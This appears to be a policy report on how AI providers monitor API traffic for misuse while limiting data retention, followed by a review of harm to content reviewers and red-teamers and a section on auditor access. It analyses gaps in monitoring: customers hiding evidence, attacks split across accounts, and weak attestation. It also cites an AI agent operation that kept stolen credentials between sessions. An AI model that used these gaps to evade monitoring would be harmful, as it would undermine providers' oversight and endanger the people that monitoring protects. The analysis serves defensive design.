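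EFS was not ready, so Anthropic restored ZDR on the Fable models for eligible customers in the meantime. Anthropic limits ZDR on these models to a customer's own internal applications, though it may extend it to business users of some products built on Claude. Anthropic can withdraw this access at any time, including in response to misuse.

### OpenAI's six settings

OpenAI now has six ways of handling the text that business customers send through its API. OpenAI describes them in its developer documentation.

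| Setting | Text kept for safety monitoring | When OpenAI's staff may read it | Who gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default logs | All exchanges, normally for up to 30 days | During a safety review | Everyone else |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None | Never | Customers OpenAI approves |
| ZDR | None | Never | Customers OpenAI approves |
| ZDR with PSP | Exchanges in the customer's own storage | If the customer shares them | Customers that set up the storage |
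| Private Retention with PSP | Flagged exchanges and a sample of others, encrypted at OpenAI | If the law requires it | Customers OpenAI notifies, for particular models |
| Safety Retention | Flagged exchanges, at OpenAI | During a safety review | Customers OpenAI notifies, to deal with a severe risk |

The exception for images that may show child abuse overrides the table, so "never" does not apply to those.

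Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR differ in what OpenAI stores for reasons other than safety. Some features need stored data, which OpenAI calls application state, to work. With Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI's main text service still saves each response for at least 30 days by default so that the customer's application can retrieve it, while ZDR turns this storage off.

Even ZDR does not stop all storage. The separate file service is not eligible for ZDR, so a file uploaded through it stays until the customer deletes it or it expires. The cache that speeds up repeated prompts can hold encrypted data for up to 24 hours. If the model passes information to an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it. A customer that has promised its own clients "zero retention" therefore has to check every feature its developers use.

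Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", is the closest of the six to Anthropic's June rule. OpenAI can impose it by declaring that a given customer can no longer use a model with ZDR. The text is then stored on OpenAI's systems, but only software reads it unless the law requires a person to. That exception works only if someone can get the text decrypted, with or without the customer's help.

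### How an alert reaches the customer

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and uses the bank's access to an OpenAI model to plan a break-in at another company. The bank has ZDR with PSP. The alert would reach it as follows:

1. The thief asks a technical question. OpenAI's ordinary classifiers check it by itself and let it through, because it looks like routine research.
2. The question and answer go into storage that the bank controls. OpenAI keeps no copy.
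3. The thief asks 40 more questions over nine days. OpenAI's automated system reads the stored exchanges together and recognises a possible attack.
4. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides from those two facts whether to restrict the bank's access.
6. The bank's security staff open the exchanges in their own storage, compare them with the employee's working hours, and cancel the stolen login.

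The bank can also send OpenAI some of the text, perhaps to appeal against a restriction or to help with an investigation.

Anthropic's EFS would work in much the same way. After Claude answers, the exchange goes to the customer's cloud storage. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the case from storage or feed it into their existing network monitoring software.

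When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead, and the text never leaves its systems. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon would not have to trust a new company with the text, but it would have to trust Amazon to run Anthropic's safeguards properly.

It is less clear what the provider learns from an alert with EFS than with PSP. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going "directly to the customer" and does not mention a copy for Anthropic.

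EFS is not quite as private as ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), although CX Today in September quoted Anthropic's claim that it offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Under ordinary ZDR there may be no stored copy anywhere, but EFS requires one, which a thief could steal or a court could demand from the customer. Many banks keep such logs anyway, so they lose little, but a small company that kept none now has a sensitive store to guard. The open databases at DeepSeek and GenNomis show how easily such stores can be exposed. However, someone who breaks into one customer's store gets only that customer's text, whereas a central log exposes everyone's.

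### Who can use the customer's keys

Both companies emphasise that customers hold the encryption keys. With PSP, a customer can even leave the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that OpenAI's staff do not have. But the provider's system cannot look for an attack in text without decrypting it, so the customer has to let the system use the key.

OpenAI's older service for customer-managed keys, Enterprise Key Management, shows how this can work. The customer keeps a master key in its own key management system, usually run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. When OpenAI's software needs to read something, it identifies itself to that system and requests decryption. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the software takes on a role that the customer has created for it. Customers can add their own restrictions, as long as OpenAI can still request encryption and decryption. Enterprise Key Management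 protects application state, so the keys for PSP may work differently.

The customer can withdraw permission at any time, after which OpenAI's software can no longer read the stored text. The key system can also log every request. If the monitoring software normally decrypts 500 exchanges an hour and suddenly decrypts 50,000, the customer can ask why.

A customer-managed key doesn't control what the software does with the text after decrypting it. The log would look the same whether the software scored an exchange and deleted it or sent a copy to an engineer. The customer still has to rely on promises that nobody will look at the text, and it can't check those promises from its side.

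### Hardware that proves which code is running

Confidential computing could replace some of that trust with a technical check. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data in memory to work on it. Anyone with full control of the machine can then read it. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its part of the memory encrypted, so even the machine's administrators can't read it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as examples of private clouds.

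Isolation doesn't help if the code inside is designed to leak. Remote attestation lets a customer check the code before handing over any data. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The customer's key system verifies the signature, compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved, and unlocks the text only if the two match. If an engineer had added one line to copy every conversation, the hashes would differ and the text would stay encrypted.

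Someone still has to read the approved code, because a hash identifies a program without showing that it is harmless. The customer could leave that to an independent expert. The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing less than $1,000, fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard, could extract the keys that some chips use for attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running the data centre always has, though outsiders rarely do.

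Neither company says in its announcement that its monitoring runs on such hardware, but OpenAI is at least interested in the idea. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. He calls this "an open area of exploration" and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems.

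Updates complicate attestation because every change to the software changes its hash. If attackers find a new jailbreak on Monday, the provider may want to improve its classifier by Tuesday. Customers who insist on inspecting each version would run the old one for days. They could avoid the delay by approving every update automatically, but attestation would then give them little assurance.

### What has shipped

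EFS entered public beta in late November, about five months after the rule that prompted it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the launch on 24 November. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, and support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Anthropic tells eligible organisations how to begin. It doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store the data and to move it in and out.

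OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP in September. Its documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option, explains how to set up the storage, and cites a technical white paper on the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's would still have been in OpenAI's own records.

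Neither company appears to have published detection results. Anthropic calls its safeguards "state-of-the-art", and its September threat report describes the sort of attack they are meant to catch. In one operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case shows that such attacks happen, but not how often EFS would detect them.

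A fair test would stage the same attacks under three conditions: with checks on single requests, with monitoring of text in the customer's storage, and with a thirty-day log that the provider's reviewers can read. The difference between the first two would show how much the stored history adds. If the third did much better than the second, regulated customers would be accepting weaker protection in exchange for privacy. They might still choose to, but at present they cannot know whether they are making that trade.

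### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both systems work best when the customer is honest and has a competent security team. A bank, for example, wants to know if someone has stolen a login or if one of its agents is breaking into a database. But if the customer's own managers are running a fraud, they receive the full alert and may learn from it what to disguise.

OpenAI would at least see the category and severity, and could suspend the company without reading the text. Anthropic might not learn of the case. It still runs its real-time classifiers on customers with temporary ZDR, and those might catch a blatant request. But they would probably miss a crime divided into small, innocent-looking steps, which is the kind EFS is meant to detect.

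The main protection is that both companies screen customers for eligibility. A front company registered last month should not pass, though an established firm with one dishonest department probably would. If OpenAI became suspicious of such a firm, it could move the firm to Safety Retention and start keeping its flagged text. But OpenAI has to give written notice first, and the exchanges that aroused its suspicion would be in the firm's own storage.

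Some customers are software companies whose products have thousands of users. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules and for any reporting the law requires. A ten-person company with a popular chatbot could have to moderate threats and decide whether to call the police. Anthropic avoids most of this problem by generally restricting temporary ZDR to internal applications.

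### An attack spread over several customers

A campaign can also use stolen logins from several companies. In the earlier example, an attacker spread fifteen suspicious requests over five accounts so that no single account stood out. A provider with a central log might link the five accounts. But if each account belongs to a different customer and each customer's text is stored separately, the monitoring software would have to compare the stores to make that link.

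Anthropic justified its thirty-day rule by saying it needs to correlate data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also mentions coordination across accounts. Neither company says in its announcement whether the new systems can compare data from different customers or only from accounts belonging to the same customer. Such comparisons are even harder on Amazon's and Google's clouds, because two companies run the monitoring separately.

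The stores would not have to share any text. In the example, each suspicious request doubles the odds, so three requests multiply them by eight. If each customer's monitor reported that number, the provider could multiply the five eights to get 32,768, which raises the starting odds of 1 in 10,000 to about 3 to 1. But the provider would have to know that the five accounts belonged together, so the monitors would also have to report something that links the accounts, such as a keyed hash of the network address or of the target's name.

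Banks might object to sharing even this much. If a bank's monitor reports a higher number than usual, the provider can infer that something is happening inside the bank. The provider must also use the same secret key for every customer's hashes in order to compare them, and with that key it can test whether a particular target appears in a particular customer's traffic.

### A false alarm the provider cannot read

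Suppose a provider monitors 5,000 customers and ten of them have a real attack in progress. The software detects nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 50 customers. The provider receives about 59 alerts, all labelled "cyber, high severity", and only nine of them are for real attacks. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber real ones whenever attacks are this rare and the software is no more accurate.

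With a central log, a reviewer could read the flagged exchanges and clear most of the 50. Under PSP, OpenAI must either suspend 50 innocent companies or wait for each to explain itself. Most honest customers will investigate and reply quickly, but a dishonest one can claim just as quickly that its staff were testing their own network, and OpenAI can't tell the two replies apart without the text.

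To prove its innocence, a customer may have to send OpenAI the text it chose PSP to protect. A hospital could perhaps remove patients' names first, but a law firm might be unable to share privileged documents at all, and so could not properly appeal. The provider and the customer could agree in advance on an independent expert who would read the disputed exchanges and report only whether the alert was right.

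Anthropic avoids some of these disputes by sending alerts to the customer's own staff, who can read everything. But it may be slow to discover that its software raises too many false alarms, because it does not use the stored text to train its classifiers, and a security team that gets frequent false alarms may not report them. Customers could send back a monthly count of real and false alarms without revealing any text. Neither company mentions such a count in its announcement.

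### A customer that deletes the evidence

A customer that keeps the text in its own account can usually delete it. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. A customer that deleted everything after a day would leave the software with only a day's history to examine. Anthropic's announcement does not give a minimum period or the length of its rolling window. An EFS customer that wanted to hide something could also withdraw the software's access to its key, which would have the same effect as deletion until access was restored.

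The provider should at least be able to tell when exchanges are missing from the customer's store, because it could compare the number stored with the number of requests it has answered. It could then suspend a customer whose store had gaps. It could also keep a salted hash of each exchange, with the customer holding the salt, to check any conversation the customer later produced in its defence. Customers with strict zero data retention (ZDR) requirements might object even to the provider keeping hashes.

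Amazon's cloud storage service has a setting that stops everyone, including the account's administrator, from deleting a file before a chosen date. A provider could require customers to use this setting for thirty days. A customer could still make the file unreadable by destroying its encryption key, unless the provider required a similar lock on the key. The customer would also be unable to honour a user's request for early deletion under European law.

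Neither company's announcement mentions any of these checks. A customer that expects a lawsuit over an attack has a legal duty to keep the exchanges, just as OpenAI would if it held them. But the victim may not discover the attack for months, and by then the customer may have deleted the text on its ordinary schedule.

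## What reading flagged material does to reviewers, and how to reduce it

Somebody eventually has to read some of the flagged text that is stored. A provider's reviewers read it to confirm flags, though under the newer privacy systems a bank's own security staff may read it instead. Researchers have barely studied these readers. Most of the evidence on how this work affects people comes from content moderators, who remove violent, sexual and hateful posts from social media, and much of it concerns images and video.

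### Distress among content moderators

Researchers worry most about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD relive terrible events in unwanted memories, avoid reminders of them, and often feel low or constantly on guard. The standard American diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to the details of other people's traumas as a possible cause, including exposure on a screen if it is part of the person's job.

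In *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) found no scientific study that had measured how many moderators had PTSD. For their literature review, they drew on research about journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives who investigate child abuse. Reporters who had interviewed moderators believed that a significant number had PTSD, but Steiger and colleagues warned that moderators who agree to such interviews may be more unwell than other moderators.

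Ruth Spence and colleagues then ran some of the first surveys. In a 2024 survey of 167 people, 53% of those who described themselves as moderators reported clinical levels of distress. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco repeated the survey at a company that moderates content for the entertainment industry and got similar results. In both surveys, people who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed. But the surveys used a ten-question test of general distress, which cannot diagnose PTSD or depression.

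Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, gave more specific questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48% above the one for depression. On average, they reported 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

The same team also interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. They diagnosed a current mood disorder in three moderators and nobody in the comparison group. The paper's finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have such a disorder is therefore based on three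 people. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly on depression.

The most alarming figures come from a lawsuit that former Facebook moderators in Nairobi brought against Meta and its contractor Sama. Medical reports on 144 of them reached the court in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed them and classed 81% as having severe PTSD. He concluded that their work was the main cause. A doctor's findings about individuals are stronger evidence of illness than a survey score, but the 144 were volunteers from a group of 185 people who were already suing. If none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among the claimants would be 63%. The reports do not cover colleagues who did not sue.

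### Why the true rate is unknown

A survey's result can depend heavily on who answers it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 moderators are unwell. If 60% of the unwell moderators respond and only 30% of the others do, the survey will show a rate of 33%. If those response rates were reversed, perhaps because unwell moderators fear that their employer will identify them, the survey would show a rate of 11%.

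A high response rate limits this error. Spence and DeMarco got responses from 160 of the company's roughly 200 moderators. If half of those 160 were distressed, the rate for all 200 would be between 40% and 60%. But the survey left out everyone who had already quit, and those who coped worst may well have been the first to quit.

Researchers often need an employer's help to reach moderators. Company staff forwarded Spence and DeMarco's survey to moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues recruited by emailing contractors of a major technology company. Microsoft funded Gauthier and colleagues' research, though they say it had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the five people who wrote Steiger's review worked for TaskUs, which supplies moderators. Unions have the opposite interest to employers. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* reports that 81% of 206 moderators wanted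 their employers to do more for their mental health.

Moderators who want to speak publicly can also face non-disclosure agreements that threaten harsh penalties, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). The Bureau also reports that Meta moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana after the lawsuits, which makes it harder to follow the same workforce over time.

Gauthier and colleagues did not test moderators before they started the job, which makes it difficult to show that the job caused their illness. Eleven of the 19 Seattle moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 other workers, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Steiger and colleagues recommend giving new moderators a mental health questionnaire before they see any content and repeating it every month for the first year. An AI company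 could easily do this with its reviewers, provided the answers went to independent researchers and never to managers.

Questionnaires that measure reviewers' mental health may not work equally well everywhere. For example, a cut-off score that identifies depression well in Seattle may be wrong for Nairobi. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) screened 1,673 papers and examined 143 that tested psychological measures in related jobs. They identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt, but found serious gaps in the countries where much of this work takes place.

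None of this casts doubt on the harm itself, because researchers have found high levels of distress in several countries using different methods. But a company can't use a figure such as 26% to predict how many of its own reviewers will fall ill.

### From images to long conversations

Sama also employed some of the first people to read harmful text for a chatbot company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent it tens of thousands of passages to label, many of them describing child abuse, murder, torture or suicide, so that OpenAI could train a classifier to recognise such text. Workers told Time magazine that they had to label 150 to 250 passages of 100 to more than 1,000 words in a nine-hour shift. Sama said they had to label 70. A worker would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250 per shift, compared with nearly eight at 70.

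All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene he had only read about. They said they rarely saw counsellors because of the pressure to work quickly, while Sama said individual and group sessions were available. Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022. The interviews show that text can cause lasting distress, but four are too few to estimate how often it does.

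Other evidence suggests that text can harm reviewers. Steiger and colleagues mention a project in which labelling ordinary news articles gave some workers nightmares. In *Awe versus Aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts, and those who had moderated longer had a stronger negative experience. Gauthier and colleagues found that among moderators in their international sample who had experienced trauma, those who habitually picture things in their minds had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms. Readers have to picture what a text describes, so text may affect such people more than its lack of images would suggest.

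A long conversation also takes much longer to review than a picture. Gonzalez and Matias cite a platform that expected moderators to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, which adds up to three hours and 45 minutes. In that time, someone who reads 240 words a minute could read nine 6,000-word conversations, at 25 minutes each. Those conversations might reveal a great deal about each user's family, job and fears. We cannot tell from the moderator studies whether reading about nine people's troubles in detail is easier to bear than watching 900 short clips.

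A reviewer at an AI company who finds a credible threat can also recommend calling the police, whereas Gonzalez and Matias define content review as work in which the reader cannot intervene. Steiger and colleagues suggest that responsibility for victims may increase both stress and pride among detectives. Reviewers could well feel the same, and an attack would be especially hard on a reviewer whose warning about it had been ignored.

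### When the tester has to play a part

AI companies also employ people, often called red-teamers, to test models by trying to make them produce harmful output. To find out whether a model would help someone groom a child, for example, a tester may have to write as the groomer, answer the model's objections in character and keep going for many turns. Testers can't skim this material the way reviewers can, because they have to think about how to make what they write persuasive.

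*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls testers' skill at thinking like an adversary an "antagonistic imagination" and points out that they succeed by finding increasingly harmful content. Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing the adversary can cause mental harms beyond those of seeing the results. A tester might feel guilty about an abusive story when a reviewer wouldn't, because the tester prompted the model to write it.

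This argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparisons with other jobs. Pendse and colleagues look at how actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators protect themselves. Actors, for instance, sometimes "de-role" after a disturbing performance by changing their clothes or talking about how they differ from the character. A company could similarly end each testing session with a conversation about something else, and avoid asking a tester to play the same kind of abuser every day. Neither idea appears to have been trialled with AI testers.

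Software can write variations on a successful prompt, and a classifier can score the answers so that the tester doesn't have to read them all. Somebody still has to think of new attacks and check a sample of the scores. Volunteers and crowdworkers depend on whatever support the organisers provide, and *AURA* (2024) warns that people who do this work could become as invisible as social media moderators.

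### Greyscale and blurred images

Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them grey, in the hope of making them less upsetting. The evidence that this works is mixed.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring on Google's moderators. The moderators worked with ordinary images for two weeks, then altered ones for two more. Greyscale increased positive feelings, such as alertness and enthusiasm, but blurring reduced them and irritated the moderators. According to Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026), 76 moderators tried greyscale and 37 tried blurring, and neither change reduced negative feelings. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the moderators might have felt better with greyscale because they expected to.

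In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to each sort nine images as sexual, graphic or safe. They compared unblurred images with five kinds of blur. A strong blur that the workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and a medium one by about 12. But when workers could reveal a small area by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as with unblurred images and took no longer.

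Revealing an area this way also seemed to make the task less draining. Of these workers, 18% said the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 51% of those who had to click to reveal each area. These are predictions from people who had spent about 15 minutes on the task, so they are weak evidence of how a moderator would feel after a year.

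In the most careful test, Lewitzka and Takarangi randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in ordinary, greyscale or blurred form. All three groups became similarly anxious and upset. They also had similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images while reading unrelated science articles for five minutes afterwards. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which may be why blurring did not help.

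In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose ordinary images, half of them because they wanted to judge accurately. Most of those who chose greyscale believed that it softened the images. But people who chose greyscale or blur did no better on measures of anxiety and mood than those who chose ordinary images, and they found their unwanted memories more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with. Accuracy hardly differed between formats, perhaps because the team had adjusted the blur so that people could still recognise the content.

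The two studies of blurring do not necessarily conflict. Lewitzka and Takarangi's participants could not adjust the blur on each image, whereas the workers who did best in Das and colleagues' experiment controlled how much they saw and when. A company that uses blurring should therefore let reviewers remove the blur quickly, and should not assume that blurring protects reviewers just because they like it.

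In *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*, Kim, Chang and Song tested six techniques for video through an online experiment and two controlled studies. Showing positive videos between the clips and making the clips look like cartoons both significantly reduced negative emotions; the experienced moderators in *Awe versus Aww* got little benefit from looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The latter paper concluded that the negative feelings these moderators had built up over the years probably outweighed the effect of the pictures.

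### Hiding parts of a conversation

A company can show reviewers less of a flagged conversation. The screen could start with a summary, such as "The user described hitting a child and asked how to hide the bruises. The model refused." The reviewer would then open the flagged passage and, if necessary, the earlier turns. If the passage is 1,000 words long and the whole conversation is 6,000, reading only the passage takes about four minutes instead of 25.

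Reviewers should not decide a case from the summary alone, because it may be wrong or leave out a detail that makes a threat credible. The original is still stored, so a sensible rule would require reviewers to read the flagged passage before any ban or police referral, and to read the earlier turns whenever the passage might be fiction.

A summary protects reviewers mainly when it saves them from reading the rest. Research on content warnings gives little reason to expect that a summary also protects reviewers by preparing them for what follows. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet found that warnings do not make upsetting material less upsetting and tend to make people more anxious beforehand.

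Reveal on request would hide each long answer until the reviewer asks to see it, like the blur in Das and colleagues' experiment. If a user requests a sexual story about a child, the request alone may justify a ban, so the reviewer would not need to open the story. An investigator who needs to know how badly the model failed would have to open at least part of it. The image results may not carry over to text, because a reader who sees half a sentence may imagine the rest, just as people imagined the details behind the blur.

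Grouping duplicates saves reviewers from reading the same thing repeatedly. Steiger and colleagues recommend it for images, and it also works well for jailbreak attempts. If an attacker sends 300 slight variations of one prompt, software can group them so that a reviewer can decide on all of them together.

The danger is that some of the 300 don't belong in the group. Suppose 30 are a different and more serious request with similar wording. A reviewer who reads five at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one of these. Reading 20, still far fewer than 300, raises the chance to 89%. For bans, the company could use smaller groups, since a mistake would affect a particular person.

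### Time limits, counselling and the right to decline

Nobody knows how much disturbing material a person can safely view in a day. Chris Harrison, a psychologist at Facebook, admitted this to a reporter, and later research has not settled the question. Spence's surveys linked more frequent exposure to more distress. Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure did not predict symptoms, but most of their moderators spent around four hours a day or less on disturbing content, so the result does not show what much longer exposure would do.

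Steiger and colleagues describe interviews in which 14 detectives who investigate child abuse online recommended starting slowly, setting a daily limit and alternating abuse material with other tasks. An AI company could follow this advice by rotating reviewers between severe and mild categories, or between reviewing and other work. But rotation requires training more people and exposes more of them to the worst material.

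A provider that limits reviewers' daily reading time needs far fewer reviewers if they read extracts instead of full conversations. Reading 1,000 conversations a day in full, at 25 minutes each, would take about 417 hours. With a daily limit of four hours per reviewer, the hypothetical provider would need 105 reviewers. It would need 18 if they read only the 1,000-word flagged passages.

Counselling reduced stress and psychological symptoms in other workplaces, and about 80% of employees were satisfied with it, according to a review of studies cited by Steiger and colleagues. But moderators need time to attend and have to trust the counsellor. Accenture said that its moderators had unlimited time for their wellbeing, while documents from some of them showed a limit of 45 minutes a week. There have also been allegations that Facebook moderators' counsellors came under pressure to reveal what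 moderators told them.

Talking to other people may matter as much. Spence, Harrison and colleagues, in *Content moderators' strategies for coping with the stress of moderating content online*, interviewed 11 moderators who had viewed child abuse material and found that they considered social support important. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had told more people about their job had milder symptoms of PTSD and depression, though healthier people may find it easier to talk. Strict secrecy about flagged records could therefore hurt reviewers. A company can forbid reviewers to reveal a recipe or a user's name and still let them tell their families that they read about violence all day and that it upsets them. It should also permit some counsellors to hear the details.

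Working conditions seem to matter too. Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among people who thought their workplace cared little about their wellbeing. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, warns about the combination of traumatic content, management by algorithm and insecure jobs. A reviewer with a strict quota can't take a break after reading a disturbing conversation without falling behind.

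Resilience training teaches people to handle stress before and during the work. Steiger and colleagues report that a two-year study of police officers supported it. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators' self-reported wellbeing for 18 months while they used a similar programme. In that time, the moderators who are coping worst may leave, which would raise average wellbeing even if the training did nothing.

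Reviewers with a right to decline can refuse a category of material without giving a reason. For example, a reviewer might decline conversations about suicide after a death in their own family. The right is most useful if refusing doesn't affect their pay. But the refused records then go to colleagues. If ten reviewers share 20 suicide conversations a day, each reads two. If four decline, the other six read more than three each, so the right is fair only if the company has spare staff.

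| Measure | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greyscale images | Tested on moderators and the public | Better mood in one trial, no benefit in the randomised one |
| Fixed blur | Tested on moderators and the public | No clear benefit, and sometimes lower accuracy |
| Reveal on hover | Tested on online workers with images | Less expected exhaustion, with the same speed and accuracy |
| Positive videos between clips | Tested with video | Less negative emotion |
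| Pleasant pictures in breaks | Tested on moderators reading text | Little benefit |
| Counselling | Tested in other jobs | Less stress and fewer symptoms |
| Resilience training | Tested on police, tracked among moderators | Benefit among police |
| Summary before full text | Only recommended | Unknown |
| Grouping duplicates | Only recommended | Unknown effect on wellbeing, but less to read |
| Rotation and time limits | Recommended by detectives | No known safe limit |
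| Right to decline | Only recommended | Unknown |

### What automated review leaves behind

The surest way to reduce exposure is to have software screen flagged material first, as Microsoft does on Azure. Reviewers then see few of the obvious cases, whether harmless or harmful, but the cases that still reach them are harder to judge and, on average, more upsetting.

Suppose 100 of the hypothetical provider's 1,000 daily flags are disturbing and 900 are not. Ten reviewers read 100 extracts each, ten of them disturbing. The provider then introduces an automated reviewer that settles 850 of the ordinary records and 20 of the disturbing ones. People now read only 130 records, but 80 are disturbing, so the disturbing share of what they read has risen from 10% to about 62%.

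The effect on reviewers depends on how many the company keeps. If it keeps all ten, each reads 13 records a day, eight of them disturbing. If it keeps only two, each reads 65, which is fewer than before, but 40 of them are disturbing, four times as many as each reviewer used to see. The remaining records are also likely to take longer, since the software has already dealt with the easy ones. A company that measures only records per person would conclude that the job had become easier.

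The company could mix some of the harmless records back into the queue. Adding 50 would reduce the share of disturbing records to 44%. Kim and colleagues' result with positive videos suggests that this might help reviewers, although a request for a CV is not much like a positive video. Even if the mixture did not improve reviewers' mood, choosing the added records at random would let the company check whether the software had wrongly cleared any.

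Automated review can also fail to spare people the worst material when the rules require a person to confirm it. For example, a company may reasonably require human review before it sends a user's name to the police. Reviewers then still have to read every credible threat, and more accurate software spares them only the false alarms.

### How many people read each record

A record that two people read causes two exposures. The table shows the effect on the hypothetical provider.

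| Arrangement | Readings a day | Disturbing readings a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader for every record | 1,000 | 100 |
| Two readers for every record | 2,000 | 200 |
| One reader, and a second for the 100 hardest records, half of them disturbing | 1,100 | 150 |
| Automated review, then one reader for the remaining 130 | 130 | 80 |
| Automated review, then two readers for the remaining 130 | 260 | 160 |

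With automated review and two readers, people read about a quarter as many records as they would with one reader and no automation, but the number of disturbing records they read is 60% higher. A company that introduces automated review and then adds a second reader as a safeguard can therefore increase the harm to its staff.

Second readers catch mistakes. If each reader is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same record only 0.25% of the time. In practice, readers tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so the benefit is smaller. A second reader makes sense for police referrals and contested bans, where a mistake has serious consequences, but one person can handle an obvious scam.

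People outside the review team are also exposed to flagged material. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account. If all of them read the conversations, that case caused as many exposures as a dozen ordinary flags. Pasting one disturbing exchange into a report for forty people causes forty exposures, half as many as the review team faces in a day under automated review with one reader. Most of those forty people have had no training in handling such material and may not know that counselling is available.

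A company can measure all this with the access log it already needs for security. Software could count how many disturbing records each reviewer has opened that week and send the next one to somebody else. The counts should not affect anyone's performance rating, or reviewers will have a reason to ask colleagues to open records for them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest regularly asking moderators how distressed they feel and giving the answers only to the moderators themselves. Comparing those answers with the log could help a reviewer notice, before becoming ill, that a particular kind of record was affecting them.

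## Access for auditors, regulators and police

Letting outside inspectors read flagged records increases the number of people who could leak them. A company may therefore prefer to publish its own account of how well its safeguards work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", because the practice has a poor record in other industries. They want independent experts to verify companies' claims using confidential information, under strict security.

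### What an auditor has to see

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence that could test it |
| --- | --- |
| Few flags are mistaken | A random sample of flagged exchanges, with the text |
| The classifier catches nearly all requests for weapon instructions | Unflagged traffic, and test prompts that the auditor writes |
| Only approved reviewers open the store | The access log, and a list of everyone who can change or bypass it |
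| The company deletes flagged text on schedule | Records of destroyed keys, and a search of tickets, chats and backups |
| Reviewers refer credible threats to the police | Threats that reviewers dismissed, with their notes and the rule in force |

Examples the company chooses can't establish any of these claims. Suppose the hypothetical provider says that 95% of its flags are correct and shows an auditor 200 correct ones. Even if 6,000 of the 30,000 flags in its store were wrong, it would have 24,000 correct ones to choose from. An honest company can mislead an auditor in the same way, because staff asked for examples tend to pick cases they have finished and understood.

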